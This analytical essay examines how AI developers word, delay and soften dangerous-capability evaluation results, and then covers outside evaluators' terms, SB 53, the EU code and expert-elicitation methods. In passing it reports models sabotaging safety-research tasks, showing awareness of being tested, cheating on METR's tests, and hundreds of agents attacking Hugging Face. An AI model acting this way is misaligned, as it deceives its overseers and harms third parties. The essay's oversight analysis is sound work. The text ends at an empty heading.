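*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, June 2025) compared what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic concluded about their models with the results they reported. Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that the companies seldom explained why strong results meant a model was safe.

OpenAI, for example, described its models as "on the cusp" of giving novices real help with known biological weapons, and therefore as just below the High threshold. On the four biology tests it reported, its o3 model scored near the limit of what one test could measure and matched or substantially outperformed human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain how it had concluded that o3 was still below the threshold, or what score would have changed that conclusion.

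Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" help users through the main bottlenecks in making a weapon. It gave scores only from six multiple-choice tests and included no human scores. Anthropic ruled out dangerous biological capability in Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model than Opus 4, and repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet was less capable. As Stein-Perlman notes, this doesn't show that Sonnet lacked the capability. In the card for an earlier model, Anthropic had warned that a set of biology questions called LAB-Bench was too easy to rule anything out. In the Claude 4 card, it reported scores below the threshold without repeating the warning.

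These criticisms do not show that the models were dangerous. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post defended high thresholds, arguing that short tests miss much of what real work requires, such as keeping track of a long project. The trial in which models did not measurably help novices in the laboratory supports that defence. But if OpenAI believed that a model could beat experts on a written test and still be little use to a novice, it could have said so in a sentence. Readers would then have known that a trial in which models did help novices would be reason for alarm, while a higher score on the same written test would not.

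Stein-Perlman also argues that companies underestimate their models by failing to get the best performance from them. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta was right that its model was not dangerous, but the test behind that conclusion was nearly worthless. Google DeepMind raised its score on an AI research test from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by giving the model several attempts instead of one. Both figures are accurate, but several attempts are closer to real use, where people can try again and keep the best answer. A model with a 15% chance of success on each independent attempt has about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

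The companies that publish most are the easiest to criticise, because they give readers more reasoning to dispute. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) credits Anthropic with a high level of detail on biology and chemistry for Opus 4, including more than ten evaluations, and Google DeepMind with a moderate level. It found no such results from the Chinese developer DeepSeek for its R1 model.

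### A threshold that depends on a staff survey

When models approach the top score on a company's tests, the company has to rely more on judgement. This had happened with most of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability by the time it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the conclusion depended heavily on a survey of employees. Anthropic would consider the model below the threshold if most respondents thought it could not automate a junior researcher's job and most thought it sped up their work less than threefold.

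An outside researcher who read the card objected that even if only a quarter of employees thought the model could do the job, that would be strong evidence of a substantial chance that it could. Under the majority rule, those employees' answers would not change the result. In an extreme case with 20 employees, nine could think the model can replace a junior researcher, a different nine could report at least a threefold speedup, and the model would still pass.

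Suppose the model can do the job, but each of the 20 employees has had too little time with it and has only a 40% chance of noticing that it can. If their errors are independent, the majority rule clears the model 76% of the time. A stricter rule, under which five dissenters block a rule-out claim, clears it only 5% of the time. If the model cannot do the job and each employee has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it can, the stricter rule produces a false alarm only about 0.3% of the time. Colleagues influence one another, so real errors would not be independent, but the majority rule still seems badly suited to a rule-out claim.

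The researcher recommended lowering the threshold, publishing the exact questions and surveying only people who had used the model for more than a week or two. In the same critique, the researcher also wrote that most of the cyber tests had become too easy and that the card had no cyber threshold. On biology, the researcher noted that the model came extremely close to the threshold in a written trial that Anthropic used to rule out serious help for moderately well-resourced state weapons programmes.

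Yet the researcher basically agreed with Anthropic's conclusions, relying on evidence outside the card, such as the model's similarity to earlier ones and independent measurements by METR. The researcher suggested that Anthropic could reasonably have admitted that evaluating capabilities well had become too hard and that it was making its best guess. Such an admission would have been less reassuring but would have described the evidence more accurately.

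### Bad news under a good headline

Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and cards from OpenAI and Google. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* finds that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the card's strongest results, because these depend on Anthropic's own testing systems, large computing budgets or versions of the model that the public cannot use.

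Its clearest example of softening concerns the model's behaviour, not a dangerous capability. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks by working against attempts to test it. Anthropic included this result in the card but, according to Simula, reported it quietly beneath a reassuring headline. In the launch announcement, Anthropic described the model's overall level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to an earlier model's.

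Both statements could be true, since one covers many kinds of behaviour and the other only one. "Seven times" is also hard to interpret without the starting rate, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% matters much less than one from 10% to 70%. Still, a reader who saw only the headline would not have learned that anything had become worse. Simula found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and considers this an industry-wide problem. It credits Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors in some respects, such as comparisons with other companies' models.

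Simula also criticises a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicit notice to users. Developers may have good reasons for such a measure, but outside testers who try those tasks on the public version might conclude that the underlying model is weaker than it is.

### Reasons for leaving things out

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives three reasons for removing material from the public version: it would reveal proprietary information, it could help people plan an attack, or the analysis was preliminary.

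The risk of helping attackers justifies withholding a good deal. If Anthropic published exactly which laboratory steps its model explains best, it would tell attackers what to ask. Companies also need to keep test questions private, because later models could learn the answers during training. But a company could write "we think it 70% likely that the model would help a novice toward a weapon" or "we would change our conclusion if twice as many novices succeeded with the model as without it" without revealing test questions or telling anyone how to make a weapon.

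Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason for holding back safety findings, though a company can fairly protect its training methods. Holding back a preliminary analysis may prevent a false alarm, but a company could call almost any unwelcome result preliminary. OpenAI published its preliminary conclusion about Astra and corrected it later, so early publication is at least possible.

### Many hands, money or weak tests

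Outsiders can't tell from the wording alone whether a conclusion is vague because people bargained over the text, because the company was protecting its sales, or because the tests were too weak to support anything clearer.

Weak tests explain part of the vagueness. Once a model has reached the top of a test's scale, testers can't learn much more from running the test again. The newest models may also be harder to test reliably. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being tested. If weak tests were the whole explanation, the testers' estimates would be widely spread or uncertain before anyone started drafting, and the wording would become clearer as soon as better evidence arrived. The Astra announcements fit this pattern, since OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to "meets" after running more tests.

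They also fit a commercial explanation. OpenAI published its firm conclusion on 1 September and released the model two days later, once stronger safeguards were ready. A company that wanted to avoid a costly delay might not state plainly that a capability was present until its safeguards were ready. An outside auditor would need to know when the decisive results came in and when the safeguards were finished to tell the two explanations apart. If firm conclusions regularly come soon after the safeguards are finished, and not soon after the results, commercial interest is the more likely cause. The auditor could also check whether wording is softer when a stronger conclusion would trigger expensive requirements.

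OpenAI's conclusion did have a commercial downside. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company limited the model's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. This is evidence against the simplest version of the commercial explanation, in which companies hide every commercially damaging finding. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model too powerful for general use is also an impressive product.

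There is least evidence about the effect of having many people draft and approve a card, because the companies do not publish their drafts. Anthropic's changelog for its *System Card* (2026) on Fable 5 lists corrections made two days after release, such as figures labelled with the wrong model's name, but no changes made before publication. If a draft gave a 70% probability that the testers had privately agreed on, and the published card said only "may", the review process would clearly be responsible. An auditor would then have to ask who requested the change. A request from scientists trying to reconcile their estimates would suggest ordinary bargaining, while one from executives or marketing staff would suggest commercial interest. OpenAI's first statement about Astra suggests that findings can be vague even without long bargaining, since the company had reached its conclusion only the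 night before and still gave no probability.

One of the most common omissions is a statement of what result would change the company's mind. Weak tests cannot explain this omission, because a company can write that statement before it runs a test, however poor the test is. It may prefer not to because a stated trigger could later force it to delay a release or pay for safeguards. A trigger can also be badly chosen. Stein-Perlman considers two of Anthropic's absurd, but readers could judge them only because Anthropic had published them.

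## When test results are published and who can hold them back

A company can weaken a warning by publishing it after people have started using the model, or by never publishing it. Outside evaluators could report the result instead, but they usually need the company's permission to test an unreleased model, and that permission comes with conditions. California and the EU now have rules about what companies must publish and when.

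### Models released before their safety documents

The table lists five models that companies released in 2025 and 2026 without a system card or similar document on the day.

| Model | Released | Safety document | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | Card to follow |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | The release was experimental |
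| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | None | Not a frontier model |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | None given |
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | None given |

If a company finished its tests before launch, it had the results by launch day, so the delay was at least as long as the gap in the table.

The delay in publishing Deep Research's test results looks like a case of slow preparation or sign-off. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) points out that at launch OpenAI described the underlying model as "medium" risk and promised a system card later. The public waited 23 days for the evidence behind that conclusion. OpenAI released the card when it extended the product from its most expensive subscription to cheaper ones, so fewer people had access in the meantime.

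OpenAI clearly chose not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, so faster sign-off would have made no difference. Its reason has some merit if the model was weaker than one already assessed, but a one-page comparison of the two would have let readers check this. Google's explanation for Gemini 2.5 Pro also rested on a decision about which releases need a report, though it did publish a short one three weeks later. The public could use the model even though Google labelled it "experimental".

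The reason for the Grok 4 delay is less clear. Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI claimed to have run internal evaluations but gave no details. xAI published a safety policy in the same month as the late card, so it may not have had a reporting process in July. According to Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, xAI violated the new policy almost immediately when it released Grok Code Fast 1.

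The delay was much shorter in 2026. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July, and handyai's *Model Drop* noted the next day that there was no model card. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July. The six-day gap is consistent with a card that was nearly finished at launch, but only the company's records of when it completed the tests, the draft and the approval could confirm this.

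Publishing no safety results is far more common than publishing them late, at least in China. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading companies released between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that matched the specific model, and nine of those results were available by launch, so faster sign-off could have helped with at most 22 models. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813. The companies may have tested some of these privately, and the count presumably includes many models too weak to need a dangerous capability evaluation, since it goes back to 2021.

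Late publication does more harm when a company lets anyone download the model. McCaslin and colleagues note that such releases are often irreversible, whereas a company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict it after bad test results. They also note that commercial launch schedules often put testers under intense time pressure. Requiring the card on launch day could therefore make it more rushed unless the company is willing to delay the launch.

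Developers can delay a public launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. It first limited the model to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess the model's capabilities, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*. The independent evaluator METR published its assessment on 26 June 2026, which gave anyone worried by it 13 days to object before the public release on 9 July.

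### The terms on which outsiders test

METR takes no payment from the companies whose models it tests, though it accepts free use of the models. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and September 2026. METR worked with the developer on twelve of them. It did the other three, all on Chinese models, without any company's involvement, so no company could ask for changes. But METR does such evaluations only after release, too late to influence the launch.

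A partnership gives METR earlier and deeper access. For METR's November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, OpenAI provided an early version and then the final one, let METR read the model's reasoning, and answered questions about how it had trained the model. METR accepted these answers without verifying them, and its conclusion partly depends on them. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that, within METR, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

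METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report. Its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 carry the same notice. METR says it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, but that OpenAI "would have had the legal right to block" conclusions based on non-public information. It warns readers not to treat the reports as robust formal oversight.

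There is no sign that OpenAI used this power to soften the GPT-5 report. In an online reply to a reader's question, Sato listed the redactions: details of the questions METR had put to OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. Sato said none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone.

The later reports also contain statements that a company determined to soften them would probably have removed. In June, METR (2026) reported that it had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same method. METR was trying to measure the model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for a task that the model completes half the time. It estimated about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR wrote that it considered none of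 its figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, and explained that it based this on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

METR's reports are also specific enough to check. In November 2025, METR estimated that in the worst case, if trends held, OpenAI's models would reach a time horizon of about 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. The 11-hour figure for GPT-5.6, measured two months after that date with an updated set of tasks, is roughly consistent with the estimate, but the 270-hour figure is not.

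METR has also publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since. It published its original review beside an updated one, so readers could see what it had thought before Anthropic proposed changes. Anthropic had given METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of an earlier assessment, so METR could see what the public would not, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

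That review came out about three months after Anthropic's report, so anyone who relied on the report in the meantime didn't know about METR's objections. METR also agreed with Anthropic about the danger and objected only to the argument. A case in which an evaluator considered a model dangerous and the company did not would show more clearly whether evaluators can publish freely.

Less is public about the terms for government institutes. The UK AI Security Institute's unfavourable finding about Mythos 5 appeared in Anthropic's card, under a headline Anthropic chose. The institute also publishes its own work, including a May 2026 finding, cited by CSIS, that the length of cyber tasks leading models can complete alone had been doubling every few months. Publishing a trend like this can warn the public without exposing one company's secrets, but readers can't use the trend to judge a particular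 model.

### Investigating an incident at the company's invitation

METR accepted tighter conditions when it investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. It worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. The table, based on METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), compares these conditions with those of the earlier model evaluation.

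| | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Hugging Face incident, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About two weeks | Six days at OpenAI's offices |
| Scope | Two types of risk that METR had chosen | Seven agreed questions, one of them added by OpenAI, about dates OpenAI set |
| OpenAI's power over the text | Approval of the whole post | Could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms |
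| Changes after OpenAI's review | None to conclusions or tone | Redactions, corrections, and edits to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone |

The seven questions covered what the agents did and why. They did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate, its own investigation was sound, or its planned fixes would work. A regulator would probably want to know those things first. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

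OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but it invited the investigators back twice and gave them much more data when they pointed out gaps. METR substantially expanded and revised its report as a result.

In its published conclusions, METR clearly states that roughly 700 agents took part in the attack and what their main motive appears to have been. It also explains which evidence was missing and how using AI to read the records might have misled it. But OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report to the company had more than 100. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked where it had done so.

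The edits to emphasis and tone are harder to assess. Any good editor might ask for the same changes, and METR stands by its conclusions. But METR also admits that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. Such a worry can soften a text even if the company never asks for softer wording, just as some IPCC authors have censored themselves.

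One of the investigators wrote more bluntly in a personal post, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Its subtitle calls the incident "a major warning shot" and says it might be the last. This doesn't show that OpenAI removed such a judgement from the joint report, because the seven questions did not cover what the incident meant for the future, and the other investigators may have disagreed.

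OpenAI published its own account on the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) put its length at 37 pages, compared with 91 for the investigators' report. METR had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand and did not check its claims, but a hurried reader could easily assume that an independent investigation had confirmed them. In a comment below *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the online forum LessWrong, one user accused OpenAI of imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for the investigation's independence.

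### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model, which the law defines by the computing power used in training. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, describe how much outside evaluators took part, and follow their own published safety policies. Developers must report serious incidents to the state, in most cases within 15 days, but those reports are not public.

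A California Assembly committee analysis described the bill as taking "a very light-touch approach". The bill requires developers to explain how they assess risks but does not specify which tests they must run or how clearly they must word the results. Developers may remove trade secrets and material that could endanger security, provided they describe the kind of information removed, justify the removal and keep the full version for five years.

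The law also bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. In the invented bioweapons trial, if testers put the chance of real help at 70%, the company would be taking a legal risk by softening this to "unlikely". But it could safely publish the blurred sentence, that the model "may offer some help". The ban may therefore lead cautious lawyers to choose blurred wording.

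The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company large enough to face these penalties. The breach Drew reported came before the law took effect, so Grok 4.5 would be a better test. A card published six days after launch would seem too late if the model falls under the law and SpaceXAI had not published the required information elsewhere.

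Companies may also challenge such laws in court. xAI has sued to block another California law, which requires summaries of training data, arguing that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, considers the case worth following for its constitutional arguments. A company could make similar arguments against SB 53.

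The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, relies more on regulators than on the public. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a full model report by the time they put a powerful model on the market, or up to 15 working days later in some cases. The public may get only a summary, with sensitive material removed. Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain objects in Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires* that companies do not have to publish until after deployment. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving it incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request.

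### What advance review protects and what it removes

Advance contact with the company can prevent serious mistakes. During the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, OpenAI warned METR that a bug might have distorted the results, and METR used only results collected after the warning unless it clearly stated otherwise. Without this contact, METR might have published the wrong figures. But OpenAI did not need the power to approve the text to give this warning.

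Keeping hazardous details secret is a better reason to let someone block a passage, because publication can't be undone. But the company doesn't have to be the only judge of what is hazardous. McCaslin and colleagues propose that the company show the withheld material to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and include that party's statement in the model report. This would give readers some assurance that the company withheld the material for safety and not to hide an embarrassing result.

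The greatest risk of a right to block reports is that it can distort the overall record even if every published sentence is accurate. Suppose an evaluator tests ten models and finds three alarming. If companies block two of those three reports, the public sees only one alarming report out of eight, and the apparent rate falls from 30% to about 13%. METR stated at the front of its August report that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to the report's conclusions. This helps readers trust that report but gives them no information about reports that were never published.

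## Collecting individual judgements before drafting

Recording each expert's views before drafting begins makes it much easier to see whether the published text has weakened them. Structured elicitation provides this record because an organiser collects the experts' judgements separately before combining them by a stated rule.

### From a question to a combined estimate

The organiser first needs a question that everyone will read in the same way. "Is the model dangerous?" is too vague, because two experts could agree on every fact and still answer differently. In the invented bioweapons case, the organiser could ask how likely it is that novices with the model will finish more stages of a specified laboratory trial than novices without it. Experts can help with the wording. In the study behind *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, the experts discussed the questions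 together and revised several before answering. Even people who study forecasting make mistakes in framing questions. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report *Introducing LEAP* after readers' comments because it had made an error in framing a question about other people's judgements.

Each expert then gives the organiser a private estimate. In a company, the organiser should probably have no power over the experts' careers, because experts may otherwise change their estimates to please their managers. In the invented case, the five experts give estimates of 35%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%.

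Next they see all five numbers, without names, and exchange reasons. The person who said 35% might explain that the written plans omit a step that ruins most first attempts. The person who said 90% might have noticed that the model explains this step when users ask. Everyone then gives a second private estimate, which can be the same as their first. Finally, the organiser combines the answers using a rule chosen beforehand. The choice between mean and median hardly matters here, since the first-round figures are 67% and 70%, but a company that picked its rule after seeing the estimates could decide to publish the lowest one.

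Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Working separately, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again, often several times. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, a medical article, objects that Delphi tries to eliminate uncertainty by forcing agreement. This criticism is fair if the rounds continue until the answers converge, but an organiser can also stop after two rounds and publish the spread of answers. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) similarly uses two rounds. Experts research the question and answer alone, discuss the anonymous answers, and answer alone again. The organiser then averages the second answers without asking anyone to agree with the result.

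### Weighting experts by their scores

Cooke's method, named after the mathematician Roger Cooke, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. For each unknown quantity, experts give a median, a low value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. The test questions, called "seed questions", come from the experts' own field, and the organiser knows the answers or will soon learn them.

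With 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one true answer below the low value, nine between the low value and the median, nine between the median and the high value, and one above it. The accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. An expert whose counts are 3, 7, 7 and 3 scores about 0.10, while one whose counts are 6, 4, 4 and 6 scores about one in a million. A second score rewards narrow ranges, so that experts gain no advantage from making their ranges extremely wide. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* calls even a twofold difference in the second score very noticeable. Accuracy therefore mostly determines the weights, and a badly overconfident expert may receive almost no weight.

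Researchers can compare these weights with a simple average by setting the weights on some of the seed questions and testing both methods on the rest. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in a commentary on expert estimates of sea level rise, cite such a test on 62 studies in support of Cooke's method. They are not neutral judges, since Cooke developed the method and Bamber and Aspinall have used it. The test also covers only seed questions, not the harder ones for which people consult experts. Good seed questions may be hard to find for AI, because someone who can accurately estimate last year's test scores may still misjudge what a new kind of model can do in a laboratory.

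### Why an average can be too cautious

A simple average can understate a danger even if nobody bargains over the number. Suppose five experts start at 50%, and each then sees a different, independent test result that raises their estimate to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Someone who knew all five results would multiply the odds and get (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, which is a probability of about 98.6%. The average of the five estimates is only 70%, which would be right if all five experts had seen the same result.

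One correction replaces the average p with

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where a higher value of a moves the answer further from 50%. With a = 1 nothing changes, with a = 2 an average of 0.70 becomes about 0.84, and with a = 5 it becomes 0.986, the right answer for five fully independent experts. Most real groups share some of their evidence, so the best value usually lies somewhere in between.

The table shows the average Brier score (lower is better) if events that a group gives a 70% chance happen 70%, 84% or 98.6% of the time.

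| Published estimate | 70% happen | 84% happen | 98.6% happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (no correction) | 0.210 | 0.152 | 0.096 |
| 84% (a = 2) | 0.231 | 0.131 | 0.034 |
| 98.6% (a = 5) | 0.292 | 0.151 | 0.014 |

The correction therefore increases the error if the experts share their evidence. The five people in the invented case all looked at the same trial, so a should be close to 1. It should also be close to 1 after the experts have thoroughly discussed their reasons, because each has by then taken the others' evidence into account. If the group has answered enough earlier questions, an organiser can estimate a from those answers.

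The correction can make estimates of unlikely dangers less accurate, because it assumes that everyone started at 50%. Suppose five experts start at 10%, and independent evidence raises each of them to 30%. Together their evidence justifies an estimate of about 99%. But the formula treats any average below 50% as evidence against the danger, so with a = 2 it lowers 30% to 16%. A company that applied it mechanically could dismiss a danger that all five experts had found evidence for.

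### Private votes on American drug panels

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside experts for advice on difficult drugs and medical devices. Until August 2007, panel members voted aloud, one after another, and explained their votes as they went. Since then they have voted at the same time, usually by pressing a button, and given their reasons afterwards.

The FDA switched its advisory panels from sequential to simultaneous voting to prevent herding, in which later voters copy earlier ones. Chan and Markou, in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, studied 563 meetings held between 1999 and 2016. They found that the share of unanimous votes fell from 45% to 26% after the switch, or to 32% after allowing for other differences between the meetings. Newham and Midjord, in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, estimate that about half of panel members would vote against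 their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, and that this happened in about 9% of the sequential votes.

Chan and Markou think herding is only part of the explanation. Members who will not hear the others' votes before casting their own have more reason to question one another first. After the change, discussions covered a wider range of topics, members shared the speaking time more equally, and the proportion of questions they addressed to a fellow member by name rose from 8% to 10%. Accounting for the wider discussion reduces the estimated effect of the voting method by more than half, and the remainder could be due to chance.

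The panels' advice also seems to have improved. Among drugs that the panels had recommended and the FDA had approved without a "boxed warning", its most prominent warning about severe side effects, 14 of 43 later received one under the old voting method and 6 of 68 under the new one. The panels recommended 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after it, so they were not simply rejecting more. Withdrawals and discontinuations over safety or effectiveness fell from 6 of 70 drugs to 5 of 145. In Goizueta Business School's *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions*, Chan uses this drop to call simultaneous voting "more than twice as effective", but the numbers are small enough that the difference could be chance.

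Even the fall in later boxed warnings may have a cause other than the panels' change of method. All the panels changed on the same day, so there is no comparison group, and Congress strengthened the FDA's powers over drug safety in September 2007. After the change, 53% of the approved drugs carried a boxed warning from the start, compared with 39% before. The panels may have become better at spotting dangers, or the FDA may have become more willing to print warnings whatever the panels advised, and either would leave fewer warnings to add later.

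FDA panel members still vote only after a long open discussion, so early speakers can influence them. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?* examined one device panel between 1997 and 2005 and found that members assigned to speak later were more likely to end up in the minority, even when everyone voted simultaneously. The reason is unclear, since simple herding would have pulled them toward the majority. But a secret vote at the end evidently does not remove every effect of speaking order. Collecting estimates before anyone speaks would at least show what people thought beforehand. The discussion is still worth keeping, because Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, find that it significantly improves the accuracy of FDA panels.

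### Separate estimates of ice loss

In 2018, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues held two-day workshops in the United States and Britain, where they asked 22 specialists for the kind of numbers that the IPCC had been reluctant to give (*Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, 2019). Each specialist gave low, median and high estimates for snowfall, meltwater and ice flow on the Greenland, West Antarctic and East Antarctic ice sheets, and the team combined them using Cooke's method. The specialists also estimated how likely one process was to be extreme if another was. Including these links raised the estimates by roughly 15%, because ice sheets that respond to the same warming may have extreme losses at the same time.

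For 5°C of warming by 2100, the combined median was a 51 cm rise in sea level from the ice sheets, with a 5% chance of more than 178 cm. In 2013 the IPCC had given a median of 19 cm and a "likely" range of 6 to 35 cm for a roughly similar scenario. After adjusting for the difference in temperature, the team put the top of its own likely range at 94 cm.

This gap doesn't prove that the IPCC had softened its members' views, because the specialists answered about five years later and could draw on new research, including work on how tall ice cliffs might collapse. An earlier elicitation, carried out before the 2013 report, would be a fairer comparison. Its answers were less spread out than the later ones, which suggests that the new research had made the specialists less certain. Nobody can check the estimates for 2100 yet, and the seed questions tested only how well the specialists judged their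 own uncertainty on other matters.

But the elicitation did produce a usable figure for the severe end of the range, where the IPCC had written only that a partial collapse "could" add up to several tenths of a metre. The two sources also differed most there. For about 2°C of warming, their medians were 8 cm apart, while the top of the likely range was 51 cm in the elicitation and 25 cm in the IPCC report.

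### Forecasts of AI against outcomes

AI progresses so quickly that people can already check many expert estimates about it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting contests). They made predictions alone and then in groups, where they tried to persuade one another. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their answers with the outcomes of the first 38 questions.

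The Forecasting Research Institute later asked 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters about AI and biological weapons for *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* (Parry, Williams and colleagues), another 77 people predicted the results of the 153-person laboratory trial described earlier. The institute also surveys a standing panel of experts every month, and reports two of these surveys in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

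The table compares some of the forecasts with what happened.

| Question | Median or typical forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025? | Experts 8.6%, superforecasters 2.3% | Yes, in July 2025 |
| When will AI match a top team of virologists at solving problems with experiments? | After 2030 | By April 2025 |
| What will AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2030? | Experts 33% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
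| How long a software task will AI complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026? | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| How many novices with mid-2025 AI will finish three core laboratory tasks? | 27% | 5.2% |
| How much carbon dioxide will machines capture from the air in 2024? | Experts 0.60 million tonnes, superforecasters 0.32 million | 0.01 million tonnes |

Some forecasts of AI progress were years too slow. The LiveCodeBench Pro outcome comes from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which also describes an even larger miss. In late 2024, the median AI researcher in a survey expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. The institute's expert panel did better.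 In 2025 it gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025), though most of that probability presumably lay well after 2026.

The Olympiad question was one of four about AI test scores in the 2022 tournament. On average, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. If the four outcomes had been unrelated, the superforecasters' estimates would imply about a 1 in 30,000 chance of all four happening. But rapid AI progress drove all four, so they are closer to one big surprise than to four independent ones.

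The group's median answer was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, but it did not beat a simple formula that extended the existing trend. Todd, a member of the expert panel, also made forecasts that were mostly too slow. He explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether AI's recent acceleration would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. An organiser could show experts both trends before they answer, and ask for a reason if they depart from the faster one.

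### Misjudging what a test score means

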